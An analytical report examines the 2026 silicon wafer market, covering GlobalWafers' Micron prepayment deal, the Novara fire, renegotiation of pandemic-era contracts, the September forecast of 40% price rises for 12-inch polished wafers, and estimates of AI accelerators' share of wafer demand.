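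Micron has also made long-term promises to its own customers. A week before the GlobalWafers announcement, it agreed to supply memory for General Motors' vehicles, as AutoTechInsight reported in *Micron signs long-term memory supply agreement with General Motors* (2026). A wafer shortage could prevent Micron from keeping such promises and leave its expensive plants partly idle. The $500 million is only about 0.2 percent of the $250 billion Micron plans to spend in the United States through 2035.

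Micron might have wanted a supplier in Texas even if wafers were plentiful. Its other American plants get their wafers from Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, and Sherman is the only operating plant in the United States that can make advanced 12-inch wafers. The deal also suits the US government, which wants domestic production. Micron's press release includes praise from the commerce secretary, the trade representative and both Texas senators.

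The agreement meets most of Hsu's conditions for expanding Sherman. In 2025 those conditions also included prepayments and government support. But Micron's $500 million would pay for only a small part of an expansion. If the $4 billion pledged for the third and fourth phases buys capacity for about 400,000 wafers a month, $500 million buys capacity for roughly 50,000. A ten-year customer may be worth more to GlobalWafers than the cash, because it makes the rest of the expansion easier to finance.

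Paying in advance is risky for Micron. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmakers signed prepaid agreements in 2017 and 2018 that became liabilities when prices fell. Wafer prices fell only slightly after that boom, so having to take wafers they did not need probably hurt chipmakers more than overpaying did. A ten-year agreement is long enough to include at least one more memory slump.

### The fire at Novara

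Less than two weeks after the Micron announcement, a fire stopped production of 8-inch (200 mm) wafers at GlobalWafers' site in Novara, Italy. The fire started in clean-room equipment and injured nobody, according to 葉 (2026), in *環球晶義大利8吋廠火災 整條產線停工*. The company's first notice dates the fire to July 21. Chen (2026), in *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*, gives July 20 local time. The dates probably differ because Taiwan is six hours ahead of Italy in summer.

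The new 12-inch line at the same site kept running, so the fire did not directly reduce the supply of wafers covered by the September forecast. GlobalWafers moved orders for 8-inch wafers to its other plants.

GlobalWafers did not say how much capacity it had lost, but older figures give an approximate upper limit. SemiMedia once put Novara's 8-inch capacity at 5 million wafers a year and said the plant brought in 10 percent of GlobalWafers' revenue. On September 14, GlobalWafers announced a partial restart that included epitaxial production. If the whole 8-inch line had been down from July 20 until then, the loss would have been about 770,000 wafers, which is about 37 MSI, or 1 percent of the industry's quarterly shipments. The true figure is probably lower, because Quartr's August digest says the fire affected only part of the line.

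The fire affected GlobalWafers more than it affected the market. Insurance covers some of the damage, but the fire and the cost of new plants later reduced the company's third-quarter profit, according to 三立新聞網's *Q3獲利驟降6成！法人喊「這矽晶圓大廠」產能迎翻轉 目標價衝760元* (2026).

### The pandemic contracts come up for renewal

In early August, GlobalWafers said that a new round of talks on long-term agreements had begun and that tighter supply could push up spot prices in the second half of the year (Chen, 2026, *GlobalWafers says AI demand is lifting utilization*). Reports late that month of price increases of at least 10 percent across wafer sizes remain unconfirmed. A 10 percent rise would return the average price to roughly its 2023 level.

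The talks matter because the agreements of 2021 and 2022 still govern much of the trade. SUMCO's were five-year contracts, so many would have ended in 2026, but the company has extended them. An unsigned Korean compilation of remarks from earnings calls, *웨이퍼 3사(SUMCO, Shin-Etsu, GlobalWafers) LTA 만기 및 가격 협상 타임라인* (2026), gives the most detailed schedule:

| Maker | When the current agreements end | Talks on new ones |
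|---|---|---|
| GlobalWafers | Not given | Price talks since the second quarter of 2025 |
| SUMCO, memory customers | Extended, but ending before the logic contracts | Expected during 2026 |
| SUMCO, logic customers | 2027 or 2028 | Expected from about the end of 2026 |
| Shin-Etsu | Mainly 2027 | Not given |

The compilation is more reliable for the substance of these remarks than for their wording, because one passage it presents as a direct quotation from Hsu matches DIGITIMES's own summary of the call almost word for word. The Shin-Etsu date comes from an October 2023 call, and the company may have changed its contracts since then.

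SUMCO extended its contracts because customers had not taken all the wafers they had agreed to buy. It let them take the rest later but refused to lower the price, which protected SUMCO while spot prices were falling. If spot prices rise above the contract price, the extensions will favour the customers, who can keep buying wafers at the old price before they have to accept a new one.

The two largest makers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, may therefore deliver many of their 2027 wafers at prices set during the pandemic. Memory contracts will probably change first. Since memory makers are the main buyers of polished wafers, this lends some support to the September forecast as it applies to prices in new contracts, but much less as it applies to the average price.

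The old contract prices are harder to establish. According to the Korean compilation, an analyst told SUMCO's managers that the previous agreements had included a 50 percent increase over three years, and they did not dispute it. The average price across the industry rose by only 10 percent between 2021 and 2023, so increases that steep cannot have been typical. But if contract prices rose while spot prices fell, a customer could face a large increase over the spot price and still pay little more than its old contract price.

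A change in the market is likely to affect GlobalWafers sooner. Long-term agreements brought in more than half of its revenue in the first half of 2025, but by September 2026, Hsu said, they covered a low share of its capacity. Revenue and capacity are different measures, but the drop suggests that many old agreements had expired. Some obligations remained at the end of March, when the company still held 23.5 billion Taiwan dollars (about $745 million) in customer prepayments, 5.5 percent less than three months earlier.

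### SUMCO's position

SUMCO also expected prices to rise. On May 12 its president, Jiro Ryuta, told analysts they could "look forward to gradual price increases", according to the Korean compilation. He gave no figure, and "gradual" does not suggest a 40 percent rise in one year.

SUMCO wanted higher prices because it was losing money. It had an operating loss of 5.2 billion yen in the first quarter, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and of 1.1 billion yen in the second, despite the record 12-inch shipments. Its second-quarter earnings before depreciation were 26.9 percent of sales, so the loss implies that depreciation was about 28 percent.

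The clearest sign of caution is a note by Phelix Lee, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar. According to its title, SUMCO sees supply tightening, but prices are still too low to justify long-term agreements. Morningstar's *3436* dates the note to November 12, 2026, so it describes SUMCO's position about six weeks after the 40 percent forecast, not in mid-2026. Lee's previous note, from August 12, was more optimistic and reported emerging interest in such agreements.

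SUMCO may be reluctant to sign multi-year contracts because it expects prices to rise and does not want to lock in today's price. But its reluctance also implies that customers were not yet offering a price it considered high enough, even after the forecast had appeared. That fits a slowly tightening market better than one in which buyers were competing for wafers at any price.

### How much of the turn comes from AI

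GlobalWafers tried to raise prices in 2025, when its margin was already falling, but found it hard to pass higher costs on to customers. By mid-2026 its costs had risen further and its 12-inch lines were full. Higher costs give a maker a reason to raise prices, but customers find it harder to refuse when plants are full because they have fewer other suppliers to turn to.

AI was the main source of the new demand, but not the only one. In SEMI's second-quarter release, a SUMCO executive credits AI-related demand for the growth in shipments and adds that industrial and automotive demand was recovering. GlobalWafers also told shareholders that its recovery had spread beyond AI. Industrial and automotive customers had spent two years using up stocks, so some of their orders would have returned without the AI boom. SEMI also expected chipmakers' investment to keep demand growing.

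AI also reduced demand for some wafers. Memory makers were giving priority to HBM, which left less memory for other devices and made that memory more expensive. SEMI suggested that this might explain weaker smartphone and PC shipments in the first quarter. Making fewer phones and PCs also reduces demand for wafers for the other chips inside them, so AI's net effect on wafer demand is smaller than the added demand from AI chips alone.

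Several of the rising costs have little to do with AI. In August, *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026) cited the conflict in the Middle East, which was raising energy and raw-material costs, and tighter Chinese controls on exports of strategic minerals. The conflict is more relevant to wafers, since melting silicon and growing crystals takes a great deal of energy. The mineral controls probably matter more for other materials on Chen's list, such as tungsten hexafluoride, a gas used in chipmaking. Hsu said in May that the price of gallium had almost doubled in six months. GlobalWafers uses gallium in its gallium nitride products, but gallium is not a usual additive in polished silicon wafers.

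Depreciation is the wafer makers' largest cost increase, and it comes mostly from plants they decided to build during the pandemic. The timing of the contract talks also goes back to that period. AI demand has given the makers more bargaining power, but they would have had to renegotiate in 2026 and 2027 anyway.

Some of the demand may also be temporary. In the second quarter, SUMCO saw some customers adding to their stocks because they were worried about supply. Those purchases tighten the market now, but they can reduce later orders if no shortage occurs.

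## Late September 2026: the forecast itself

The Commercial Times published the forecast on September 23, 2026, and attributed it to an industry survey (业界调查), a phrase that can mean either a formal poll or enquiries among people in the trade. According to the survey, new long-term agreements for 2027 would raise the price of 12-inch epitaxial wafers by 15 to 25 percent and that of 12-inch polished wafers by 40 percent or more. Some second-tier customers would pay over 50 percent more. Prices could keep rising in 2028, but the summary on 东方财富网 includes no figure.

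According to the same summary, the industry broadly expected to renew the expiring pandemic contracts at prices at least 10 percent higher, because raw materials, electricity and plant construction had become much more expensive over the previous two or three years. The much higher 40 percent figure came from the survey.

### How the forecast spread

The forecast reached mainland China the same day. 东方财富网 carried an account from the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, at 8:07 p.m. Half an hour later, 金融界 published *半导体12英寸硅片长约“涨声”起 部分涨幅或超50%* (2026), two paragraphs from the investment site Gelonghui in nearly identical words. The next morning, 东方财富网 carried *半导体12英寸硅片供需趋紧 2027年长约涨价趋势逐步确立* (2026), in which the news agency Cailianshe repeated the figures and listed two Chinese wafer makers, Lion Microelectronics and ESWIN, as related stocks. TweakTown had an English version by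 September 28.

These articles all give the same figures, and the three earliest cite the Commercial Times. They show that investors were interested in the forecast, but they do not make it more likely to be right.

The wording became firmer in later coverage. The STAR Market Daily wrote that the increase for polished wafers "may" reach 40 percent or more. Two days later, the technology site Kuaikeji, in an article on 新浪网, left out the "may" and changed "40 percent or more" to "over 40 percent". The article also added an unnamed analyst's forecasts for AI chips, packaging and GlobalWafers' average price. A reader could easily mistake those forecasts for results of the same survey.

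### Why polished wafers would rise more

Epitaxial wafers, the type most closely tied to AI processors, have the smaller forecast increase, even though the coverage attributes the tight market to AI. Kuaikeji describes them as especially important for advanced AI chips and notes that leading foundries such as TSMC use them in large numbers.

Part of the difference may arise because makers add the same amount to both prices, which is a smaller percentage of the more expensive epitaxial wafer's price. Lion's average prices are 333 yuan for a polished wafer and 795 yuan for an epitaxial one. Raising the polished price by 40 percent would add 133 yuan. Adding the same 133 yuan to the epitaxial price would raise it by 17 percent, which is within the forecast range.

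Lion's averages probably exaggerate the price gap between the two products, but the explanation works for a wide range of prices. If an epitaxial wafer costs 1.6 to 2.7 times as much as a polished one, adding the same amount to both prices raises the epitaxial price by 15 to 25 percent when it raises the polished price by 40 percent.

Polished wafer prices also had room to recover after falling in 2025. By late August 2026, makers had begun applying higher quotes to 12-inch polished wafers while still negotiating over smaller sizes, according to 三立新聞網's *矽晶圓三年來首度喊漲10%！環球晶、台勝科、合晶喜吃香* (2026). This makes it more plausible that polished wafers would lead the increases in 2027, but part of the forecast rise may already have happened. If a customer's price rose 10 percent in August and the 40 percent includes that increase, the remaining rise is about 27 percent (1.40 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.27).

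The second-tier customers are presumably smaller chipmakers. They have less bargaining power because a wafer maker with full plants can do without a small order, but not Samsung's or TSMC's. Some of them may also have bought at low spot prices during the slump, so the same new price would be a larger percentage increase for them.

### When spot prices pass contract prices

The STAR Market Daily said 12-inch spot prices were expected to rise above contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would give wafer makers important support in the 2027 talks.

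The outcome of such talks depends on what each side can do if they fail. While spot wafers are cheaper than contract wafers, a chipmaker whose agreement is ending can let it lapse and buy on the spot market. Once spot prices rise above contract prices, that option becomes expensive, and the wafer maker can refuse a low offer because other buyers will pay more for the same capacity.

Customers with unexpired contracts also affect the spot price. Once their contract price is below the spot price, they have a strong incentive to take the full contracted quantity, including any deliveries they postponed during the slump. Makers then have fewer wafers to sell on the spot market, which pushes the spot price up further just as other customers are negotiating new agreements.

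This advantage has limits. A maker that moved a large customer's whole volume to the spot market would drive the spot price down, and it could sell only to chipmakers that had already qualified its wafers.

Estimates by the Japanese bank Nomura give a rough idea of the gap between spot and contract prices. Spot prices for silicon wafers rose 5 to 10 percent in the first half of 2026, and Nomura had originally expected another 10 percent in the second half, according to 理財周刊's *12吋晶圓稼動率提升法人喊環球晶目標價1200元* (2026). Together, the two increases would come to 16 to 21 percent over the year. If that was just enough to bring spot prices level with contract prices, spot wafers were about 13 to 17 percent cheaper than contract wafers at the start of 2026. The estimate is loose because Nomura's figures are not specific to 12-inch wafers.

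### The missing starting price

The published figures do not include the price from which the 40 percent is measured, and the choice makes a large difference.

If the 40 percent increase is measured from the existing contract price, and the spot price only reached that level in the fourth quarter, a customer signing a new agreement then would be promising to pay about 40 percent more than the spot price. That would be a very large premium for a secure supply, though a chipmaker might accept it if it expected spot prices to climb steeply in 2027 or feared that it would not get enough wafers.

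If the 40 percent increase is measured from the low spot price of early 2026, the new contract price would be only about 16 to 21 percent above the old one, according to the estimate based on Nomura's figures. That fits the industry's expectation of an increase of at least 10 percent for expiring contracts. It is also close to the 10 to 20 percent rise in wafer prices that five Taiwanese brokers expected by early November, according to 三立新聞網's *環球晶跌逾6成還有戲？* (2026).

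A low starting price is the more plausible of the two because it makes the figures consistent with one another, but this is an inference. The starting price may also have differed between customers.

The accounts of the survey also leave out how many people answered it and who they were. Who answered matters because a wafer maker is likely to name its asking price, while a chipmaker is likely to name the price it hopes to pay. GlobalWafers' customers had only just begun to sign new agreements in September, so many of the figures were probably offers or expectations. The accounts don't give the share of wafers that the new agreements would cover either, and without it nobody can turn the forecast into an average price for the whole market.

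### Doris Hsu's statement

Shortly before the forecast appeared, GlobalWafers chair Doris Hsu said the wafer market had entered a period of rising prices. Hsu said contract prices were rising along with spot prices, reflecting a change in how customers saw future demand and supply.

Hsu knows GlobalWafers' contract prices, so the statement is better evidence that some of them were rising than an anonymous survey would be. But it supports only the direction of the forecast, because the articles that quote it give no percentage for the increases. The other price increases in the STAR Market Daily's account are modest or concern products other than 12-inch wafers. Wafer Works, a smaller Taiwanese maker, had raised its quotes for 6-inch wafers and for some customers' 8-inch wafers, and was negotiating further 8-inch increases starting in 2027.

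Long-term agreements still covered a small share of GlobalWafers' capacity in September. Hsu expected that share to keep growing and said the company would plan its capacity to match. Because the share was small, a few agreements at higher prices would have been enough to make the statement about contract prices true, and GlobalWafers was free to charge new prices for much of its output in 2027.

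GlobalWafers benefits when customers expect prices to rise, because they may sign contracts sooner to avoid paying more later. It also set the terms of an overseas fundraising on September 22, the day before the Commercial Times published the forecast. That fundraising and a separate one by Zhen Ding, a circuit-board maker, raised a combined total of more than 70.6 billion Taiwan dollars (about $2.2 billion), according to 三立新聞網's *單日吸金706億 這2檔後市看好？* (2026). Investors usually offer better terms to a company whose prices they expect to rise. None of this shows that Hsu was wrong or that GlobalWafers supplied the survey's figures, but it is a reason to give more weight to signed prices than to the company's outlook.

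### The forecast for GlobalWafers' average price

三立新聞網's article on the fundraising also reports that a broker expected GlobalWafers' average selling price for 12-inch wafers to rise by 32.6 percent in 2027 and by another 36.9 percent in 2028. 新浪网 gives the same forecast in dollars, with the price rising from $92 in 2026 to $122 in 2027 and $166 in 2028, an increase of 80 percent in two years.

Neither article names the broker, but it was probably KGI, a Taiwanese securities firm. In early July, 理財周刊 reported that KGI had set a target of 1,500 Taiwan dollars for GlobalWafers' shares and expected earnings of 131 dollars per share in 2028. In September the unnamed broker kept its target at 1,500 and expected earnings of 133.9 dollars per share. Other brokers had lower targets, including Nomura at 1,200 in July and a Taiwanese broker that had raised its target to 1,400 by mid-September, according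 to 三立新聞網's *矽晶圓缺貨潮倒數 供需缺口飆至24%！法人喊「這大廠」目標價至1400元* (2026).

The estimates for 2027 are further apart. In July, KGI expected earnings of 75 Taiwan dollars per share, while the September forecast was 59.9. If the September forecast also came from KGI, the firm had cut its 2027 estimate by a fifth and left its 2028 estimate almost unchanged.

KGI was much more optimistic about GlobalWafers than most analysts. In July it forecast 32.9 Taiwan dollars per share for 2026, while most foreign brokers and analysts expected between 20 and 21.12, apparently for the same year.

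The $92 starting price is reasonable. It works out at about 84 cents per square inch, slightly less than the 2025 average of 88 cents for wafers of all sizes, based on SEMI's totals. The $166 price for 2028 is much harder to accept. It works out at $1.51 per square inch, more than the industry average of $1.40 in 2008, although that average covers all sizes and neither price is adjusted for inflation. The forecast rise of 80 percent is also far larger than the 45 percent by which SUMCO's 12-inch prices rose in the two years after late 2016, during the last severe shortage.

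Brokers expected such increases because they expected the shortage to grow. The broker with the 1,400 target thought the gap between supply and demand would widen from 8 percent in 2026 to 24 percent in 2028. In 2017 GlobalWafers expected a shortage of only 3 percent, and 12-inch prices rose by 20 to 30 percent that year. An 8 percent shortage in 2026 should therefore have raised spot prices by more than the 5 to 10 percent they rose in six months. The broker may have counted orders that customers wanted to place but would cut back if prices rose.

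The broker's price forecast and the Commercial Times survey may not be independent. They appeared on the same day, and 三立新聞網 and the STAR Market Daily use almost the same phrase about an established trend of rising contract prices (長約漲價趨勢確立). Either the broker or the newspaper may have drawn on the other's research.

### From contract prices to average prices

At first sight the forecast of a 32.6 percent rise seems to support the forecast of 40 percent. But the 40 percent applies only to wafers sold under new agreements, while the 32.6 percent applies to every 12-inch wafer GlobalWafers sells. If all wafers start at the same price and the old prices do not change, the calculation is:

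rise in the average price = share of volume repriced × rise in the new price

| Share of volume repriced | Average rise if new prices are 20 percent higher | Average rise if new prices are 40 percent higher | Average rise if new prices are 50 percent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 7% | 13% | 17% |
| Half | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Four-fifths | 16% | 32% | 40% |
| All | 20% | 40% | 50% |

If GlobalWafers charged 40 percent more for a third of its wafers, its average price would rise by about 13 percent. For the average to rise by 32.6 percent, it would have to charge 40 percent more for about four-fifths of its wafers (32.6 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.82).

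GlobalWafers could come closer to that share than Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, which may have more of their 2027 wafers tied to pandemic-era prices. A large rise in GlobalWafers' average price would therefore not mean that prices across the whole market had risen as much.

The product mix makes 32.6 percent harder to reach. Suppose epitaxial wafers bring in half of GlobalWafers' 12-inch revenue and their price rises by 20 percent, the middle of the survey's range, while the price of polished wafers rises by 40 percent. The average price would then rise by 30 percent, even if the company charged the new prices for every wafer. To reach 32.6 percent, it would need larger increases, a higher share of revenue from polished wafers, or a shift in sales toward more expensive products.

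The average price for 2027 also depends on when the new agreements start. If they started at an even pace through the year, only about half of the wafers sold in 2027 would carry the new price. GlobalWafers could be charging 40 percent more for every wafer by the end of December, but its average price for the year would have risen by only 20 percent. The average would then rise another 17 percent in 2028 (1.40 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.17) without any further change in contract prices.

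A single round of 40 percent increases, however early it starts, would raise the average price from $92 to about $129, short of the $166 the broker forecasts for 2028. To reach $166, GlobalWafers would have to raise all its 12-inch prices by a further 29 percent, so the broker must have assumed another large round of increases or a much more expensive mix of wafers.

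## How AI chips, memory and packaging use wafers

AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, probably account for no more than about 7 percent of the wafer area sold in 2026, including the wafers for their memory and packaging. But they account for a much larger share of the growth in demand, which raises prices once wafer plants are nearly full. The other chips in a server add to demand, most of it for memory.

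### The silicon in an AI server

The processor consists of one or more dies, the chips that a foundry cuts from a processed wafer. Accelerator dies are among the largest made, so few fit on a wafer and a single defect wastes a lot of silicon. Foundries make these dies on epitaxial wafers.

Stacks of HBM sit beside the processor. Each stack holds 8 to 16 memory dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM, presumably for the same amount of memory, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). Vertical connections take up part of each HBM die, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack.

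The processor and its memory stacks usually sit on an interposer, a layer of fine wiring that connects them. Silicon interposers are also made from wafers, in addition to those used for the processor and memory. TSMC calls this kind of packaging CoWoS.

A server also needs central processors (CPUs) to run its operating system and feed data to the accelerators. They use little silicon. If the world buys 40 million server CPUs a year and each wafer yields 50, making them takes 800,000 wafers, or about 88 million square inches (MSI), which is 0.6 percent of 2026 shipments.

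The ordinary DRAM attached to those CPUs uses more wafers, as does the flash memory that stores data in solid-state drives. On a November 2025 call transcribed in Alpha Spread's *Sumco Corp Q3-2025 Earnings Call*, SUMCO's then chief executive, Mayuki Hashimoto, expected servers' use of advanced logic chips to grow by around 30 percent and their use of DRAM by 17 to 18 percent, apparently per year. He expected wafer use for phone and PC memory to barely grow, because makers would fit more memory into the same area about as fast as demand grew. Demand for server memory was growing too fast for those density gains to offset.

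Hashimoto did not expect flash memory to increase demand for wafers soon, because flash makers still held large stocks of them. By August 2026, SUMCO was citing both server drives and AI as sources of strong demand for 12-inch wafers, according to Quartr.

AI data centres also need power chips and photonic components, which carry data as light. SEMI noted in July that AI-related demand had spread to both. Many power chips use smaller wafers, so this demand adds less to the 12-inch market.

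### Wafers per accelerator

Nvidia's B300 accelerator has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, each with twelve memory dies. Each processor die is close to 858 mm², the largest area that chipmaking machines can print in one exposure. The calculation below uses a round 800 mm² for each.

A common approximation for the number of dies on a wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the terms are 88.4 and 23.6, which leaves about 65 dies before any are lost to defects.

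Nvidia and its suppliers do not publish yields (the share of dies that work), so the yields in this table are assumptions. The other die areas are approximate too.

| Part | Area of each (mm²) | Number per wafer | Assumed yield | Number needed | Wafers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor die | 800 | 65 | 60% | 2 | 0.05 |
| HBM memory die | 120 | 528 | 70% | 96 | 0.26 |
| HBM base die | 120 | 528 | 90% | 8 | 0.02 |
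| Silicon interposer | 2,800 | 16 | 100% | 1 | 0.06 |
| Total | | | | | 0.39 |

The number of interposers comes from fitting squares into a circle, because the formula underestimates the count for pieces this large, giving only 12 or 13.

One accelerator therefore takes about two-fifths of a wafer, and two-thirds of that goes into memory dies. The processor, the part most people call an "AI chip", accounts for about an eighth.

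The total depends heavily on yields. It would rise to 0.52 wafers if only 40 percent of processor dies and 50 percent of memory dies worked, and fall to 0.33 with yields of 80 and 85 percent. The interposer figure is too high for the B300, because Nvidia uses a version of CoWoS that replaces most of the silicon interposer with small silicon bridges in an organic layer.

The server's ordinary memory would add to this. In Nvidia's GB300 systems, one CPU with up to 480 GB of DRAM serves two accelerators, so each accelerator's share is up to 240 GB. At a quarter to a third of HBM's wafer use per gigabyte, that share takes roughly another 0.05 to 0.07 wafers, about as much silicon as the processor dies.

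### AI's share of the wafer market

Accelerator makers do not report their shipments on a common basis, but packaging capacity limits how many accelerators they can make. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk that TSMC will process at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month at some point in 2027. Analysts cited with the wafer price forecast expected CoWoS capacity to grow by 70.9 percent that year. Together, these figures imply about 117,000 wafers a month in 2026.

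If every CoWoS wafer carried 16 accelerators like the B300, TSMC could package about 22 million accelerators in 2026. At 0.39 wafers each, they would use 8.8 million wafers, or about 960 million square inches (MSI). SEMI expects 2026 shipments of 14,420 MSI, according to DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%* (2026). Accelerators would take about 6.7 percent of the world's wafer area, or between 6 and 9 percent with the other yields above.

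The same calculation for 2027 gives about 1,650 MSI if TSMC runs at 200,000 wafers a month all year. SEMI's figures for 2026 and 2029 (17,034 MSI) imply growth of 5.7 percent a year and a 2027 total of about 15,240 MSI, so accelerators' share would be about 11 percent.

These estimates are probably high. TSMC will not have its full 2027 capacity in January, and equipment makers told Chen in July that they were still waiting for TSMC to finalise orders, with delivery taking at least seven to nine months. But other companies also package accelerators, which would tend to make the estimates too low.

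Accelerators take up a somewhat larger share of 12-inch wafers than of all wafers, because nearly all of them are made on 12-inch wafers. SUMCO expects demand for 12-inch wafers to approach 10 million a month by 2028, which would be about four-fifths of the total wafer area SEMI projects. On that basis, accelerators would account for about 8 percent of 12-inch wafer area in 2026 and 13 percent in 2027.

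A rough check against SUMCO's sales suggests that an 8 percent share for accelerators across the market is plausible. Advanced logic and HBM brought in about 20 percent of SUMCO's 12-inch revenue in late 2025, according to Alpha Spread's summary of the call. The market-wide share for accelerators should be lower, because that category includes phone processors and other advanced chips unrelated to data centres, and because SUMCO specialises in wafers for such chips.

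### The rest of the growth

Servers as a whole use much more silicon than accelerators do. Siltronic's April *Investor Presentation* (2026) estimates how much wafer area each type of product used in 2025 and how fast that area would grow in 2026. Multiplying the two gives each product's contribution to total growth.

| End use | Share of wafer area, 2025 | Expected growth, 2026 | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
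|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 21% | −10% | −2.1 |
| Servers | 18% | 44% | 7.9 |
| Cars | 16% | 3% | 0.5 |
| PCs | 14% | −10% | −1.4 |
| Industry | 13% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Other | 18% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | 7% | 6.7 |

Without the growth in servers, the world would have used about 1 percent less wafer area in 2026 than in 2025. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand Forecast* (2026) also predicted growth of nearly 7 percent, mostly from demand for AI chips, particularly GPUs (the most common type of accelerator) and HBM.

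According to Siltronic's figures, servers would use about 24 percent of all wafer area in 2026. Accelerators account for at most 7 percentage points of that. The other 17 or so are for CPUs, ordinary memory, flash drives, networking and power chips, including some in servers that do no AI work. The remaining 76 percent of wafer area goes into phones, cars, PCs and other products.

AI therefore explains the growth in wafer demand, though most wafers still go to other uses. But the expected fall in demand from phones and PCs offsets more than two-fifths of the growth from servers. Siltronic attributes that fall partly to memory makers favouring servers.

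The memory boom also looks much bigger in revenue than in wafer demand. Siltronic expected DRAM makers' demand for wafers to grow by only 6 to 7 percent in 2026. Its estimate starts from DRAM revenue and removes the effects that do not require new wafers. Much of the revenue growth comes from higher prices, and some of the increase in memory sold comes from fitting more memory on each wafer. DRAM makers could also use wafers they already had in stock, and full plants limited how many more they could start processing.

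HBM adds to wafer demand when memory makers build new lines, so not every HBM wafer is extra demand. When a memory maker moves a full production line from ordinary DRAM to HBM, total memory output falls, but the line uses roughly the same number of blank wafers. In its report on 2025, Siltronic wrote that AI had not yet increased its sales, even though the amount of silicon in each AI application was rising significantly.

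### The 2027 volume forecasts

The article by the technology site Kuaikeji on 新浪网 gives forecasts of AI-related growth in 2027 alongside the wafer price forecast. CoWoS capacity would grow by 70.9 percent, shipments of GPUs and custom AI chips by 44.9 percent, and combined CPU shipments from Intel, AMD and Nvidia by 36 percent.

Kuaikeji credits the forecasts to unnamed analysts and uses them to argue that chip plants will run closer to full capacity and need more interposers. The forecasts appear just before the one for GlobalWafers' average price, so all the figures may come from the same broker, probably KGI.

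If the volume forecasts and the price forecast come from the same source, the volume forecasts do not independently support the price forecast. A broker that expected fewer AI chips would have forecast a lower wafer price.

The percentages also make the added wafer demand look larger than it is. If accelerators used 960 MSI in 2026, growth of 44.9 percent would add about 430 MSI, or 3 percent of all shipments that year. That is still about half of the 820 MSI of growth that SEMI's path implies for the whole market. But some of the extra HBM would come from converted DRAM lines, so accelerators' net contribution is probably smaller.

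The CPU forecast presumably covers servers only, since PC sales are weak. On the assumptions above, growth of 36 percent would add 0.2 percent to world wafer demand. More CPUs would raise wafer demand mainly through the ordinary memory each one needs.

CoWoS capacity would grow 70.9 percent, while chip shipments would grow 44.9 percent. If TSMC used all of that capacity, the average accelerator would take up about 18 percent more packaging area than in 2026 (1.709 ÷ 1.449 ≈ 1.18). That is possible because newer accelerators combine more dies and more HBM. TSMC may also be building capacity ahead of demand. If so, the 70.9 percent overstates the growth in its purchases of interposer wafers.

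### How a small shortage becomes a large price rise

A 3 percent increase in demand can raise prices sharply because wafer supply cannot respond quickly. A wafer maker using 85 percent of its capacity can fill 10 percent more orders and still have capacity to spare. At 95 percent, the same increase leaves it about 4 percent short, and no new plant can start in time. Chipmakers then bid up the price to avoid leaving their own plants idle.

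In the last shortage, GlobalWafers expected a 3 percent shortfall in 2017, and prices rose 20 to 30 percent, or 7 to 10 percent for each percentage point of shortfall. At that rate, a 40 percent increase across the market would require a shortfall of 4 to 6 percent. The ratio is only a rough guide because it comes from a single episode and one company's estimate of the shortfall.

By the summer of 2026, wafer makers had little spare 12-inch capacity. SUMCO expected to be using all of its 12-inch capacity by the fourth quarter, according to Quartr, and had no plans to restart its postponed plants unless wafer prices rose significantly. Quartr's *Siltronic (WAF) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also reports high use of 12-inch capacity, but Siltronic expected a gradual recovery rather than explosive growth.

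Capacity can also be short for one grade of wafer and plentiful for another. In November 2025 Hashimoto said the industry's 12-inch shipments were back at their 2022 peak, but much of the capacity added since then was not needed. SUMCO's new lines for advanced chips were filling up while its older lines were emptying. Under those conditions, AI could cause a shortage of the best wafers without raising the price of ordinary ones. A price rise for polished wafers generally requires the older lines to fill up too, so the recovery in cars and industry matters even though it is much smaller than the growth in servers.

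### Stocks of unused wafers

Chipmakers' wafer inventories can hide a rise in demand or make it look larger than it is. A chipmaker that starts making more chips can first use the wafers it already has, without ordering more. When it later rebuilds its inventory, it buys more wafers than it uses.

Restocking can raise wafer purchases by as much as a year's normal growth. If every chipmaker went from 50 days of wafer stock, roughly what 沪硅产业 (NSIG) reports for its customers, back to the boom-year level of 90 days within a year, purchases would exceed use by about 11 percent (40 ÷ 365). Orders would fall back once the stocks were full, even if chip production stayed the same.

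In late 2025, chipmakers' wafer inventories still obscured demand. Hashimoto said memory makers' inventories were stabilising, but makers of older logic chips still held many months' supply. Wafers for the most advanced processors were selling quickly. According to Alpha Spread's summary, inventories will return to normal in 2027 at the earliest.

By August 2026 some of SUMCO's customers were adding to their wafer stocks while others were still using theirs up. The gap between two annual forecasts may also reflect some restocking. In April, Siltronic estimated 7 percent growth in the wafers chipmakers use, which excludes changes in stocks. In October, SEMI forecast wafer shipments about 11 percent above the 2025 total. The 4-point gap equals about 430,000 12-inch wafers a month. Some of it must reflect stronger demand since April, and the two organisations may count differently. But if even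 half of it is restocking, the market is less tight than it appears from shipments.

### Why polished wafers might rise more

In the September forecast, prices rise less for epitaxial wafers than for polished ones, even though foundries use epitaxial wafers for AI processors. The worked example makes this much less surprising. An accelerator's processor dies need about 0.05 epitaxial wafers, while its HBM and interposer need about 0.34 wafers, probably all or nearly all polished. An AI accelerator may therefore use six or seven times as much polished wafer as epitaxial.

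The ratio depends on the packaging and the type of HBM. It would be closer to four without the silicon interposer and with base dies made by a foundry on epitaxial wafers. Foundry-made base dies are becoming more common with HBM4, the newest generation. Sean reports that HBM4 will make up 51 percent of HBM shipments in 2027.

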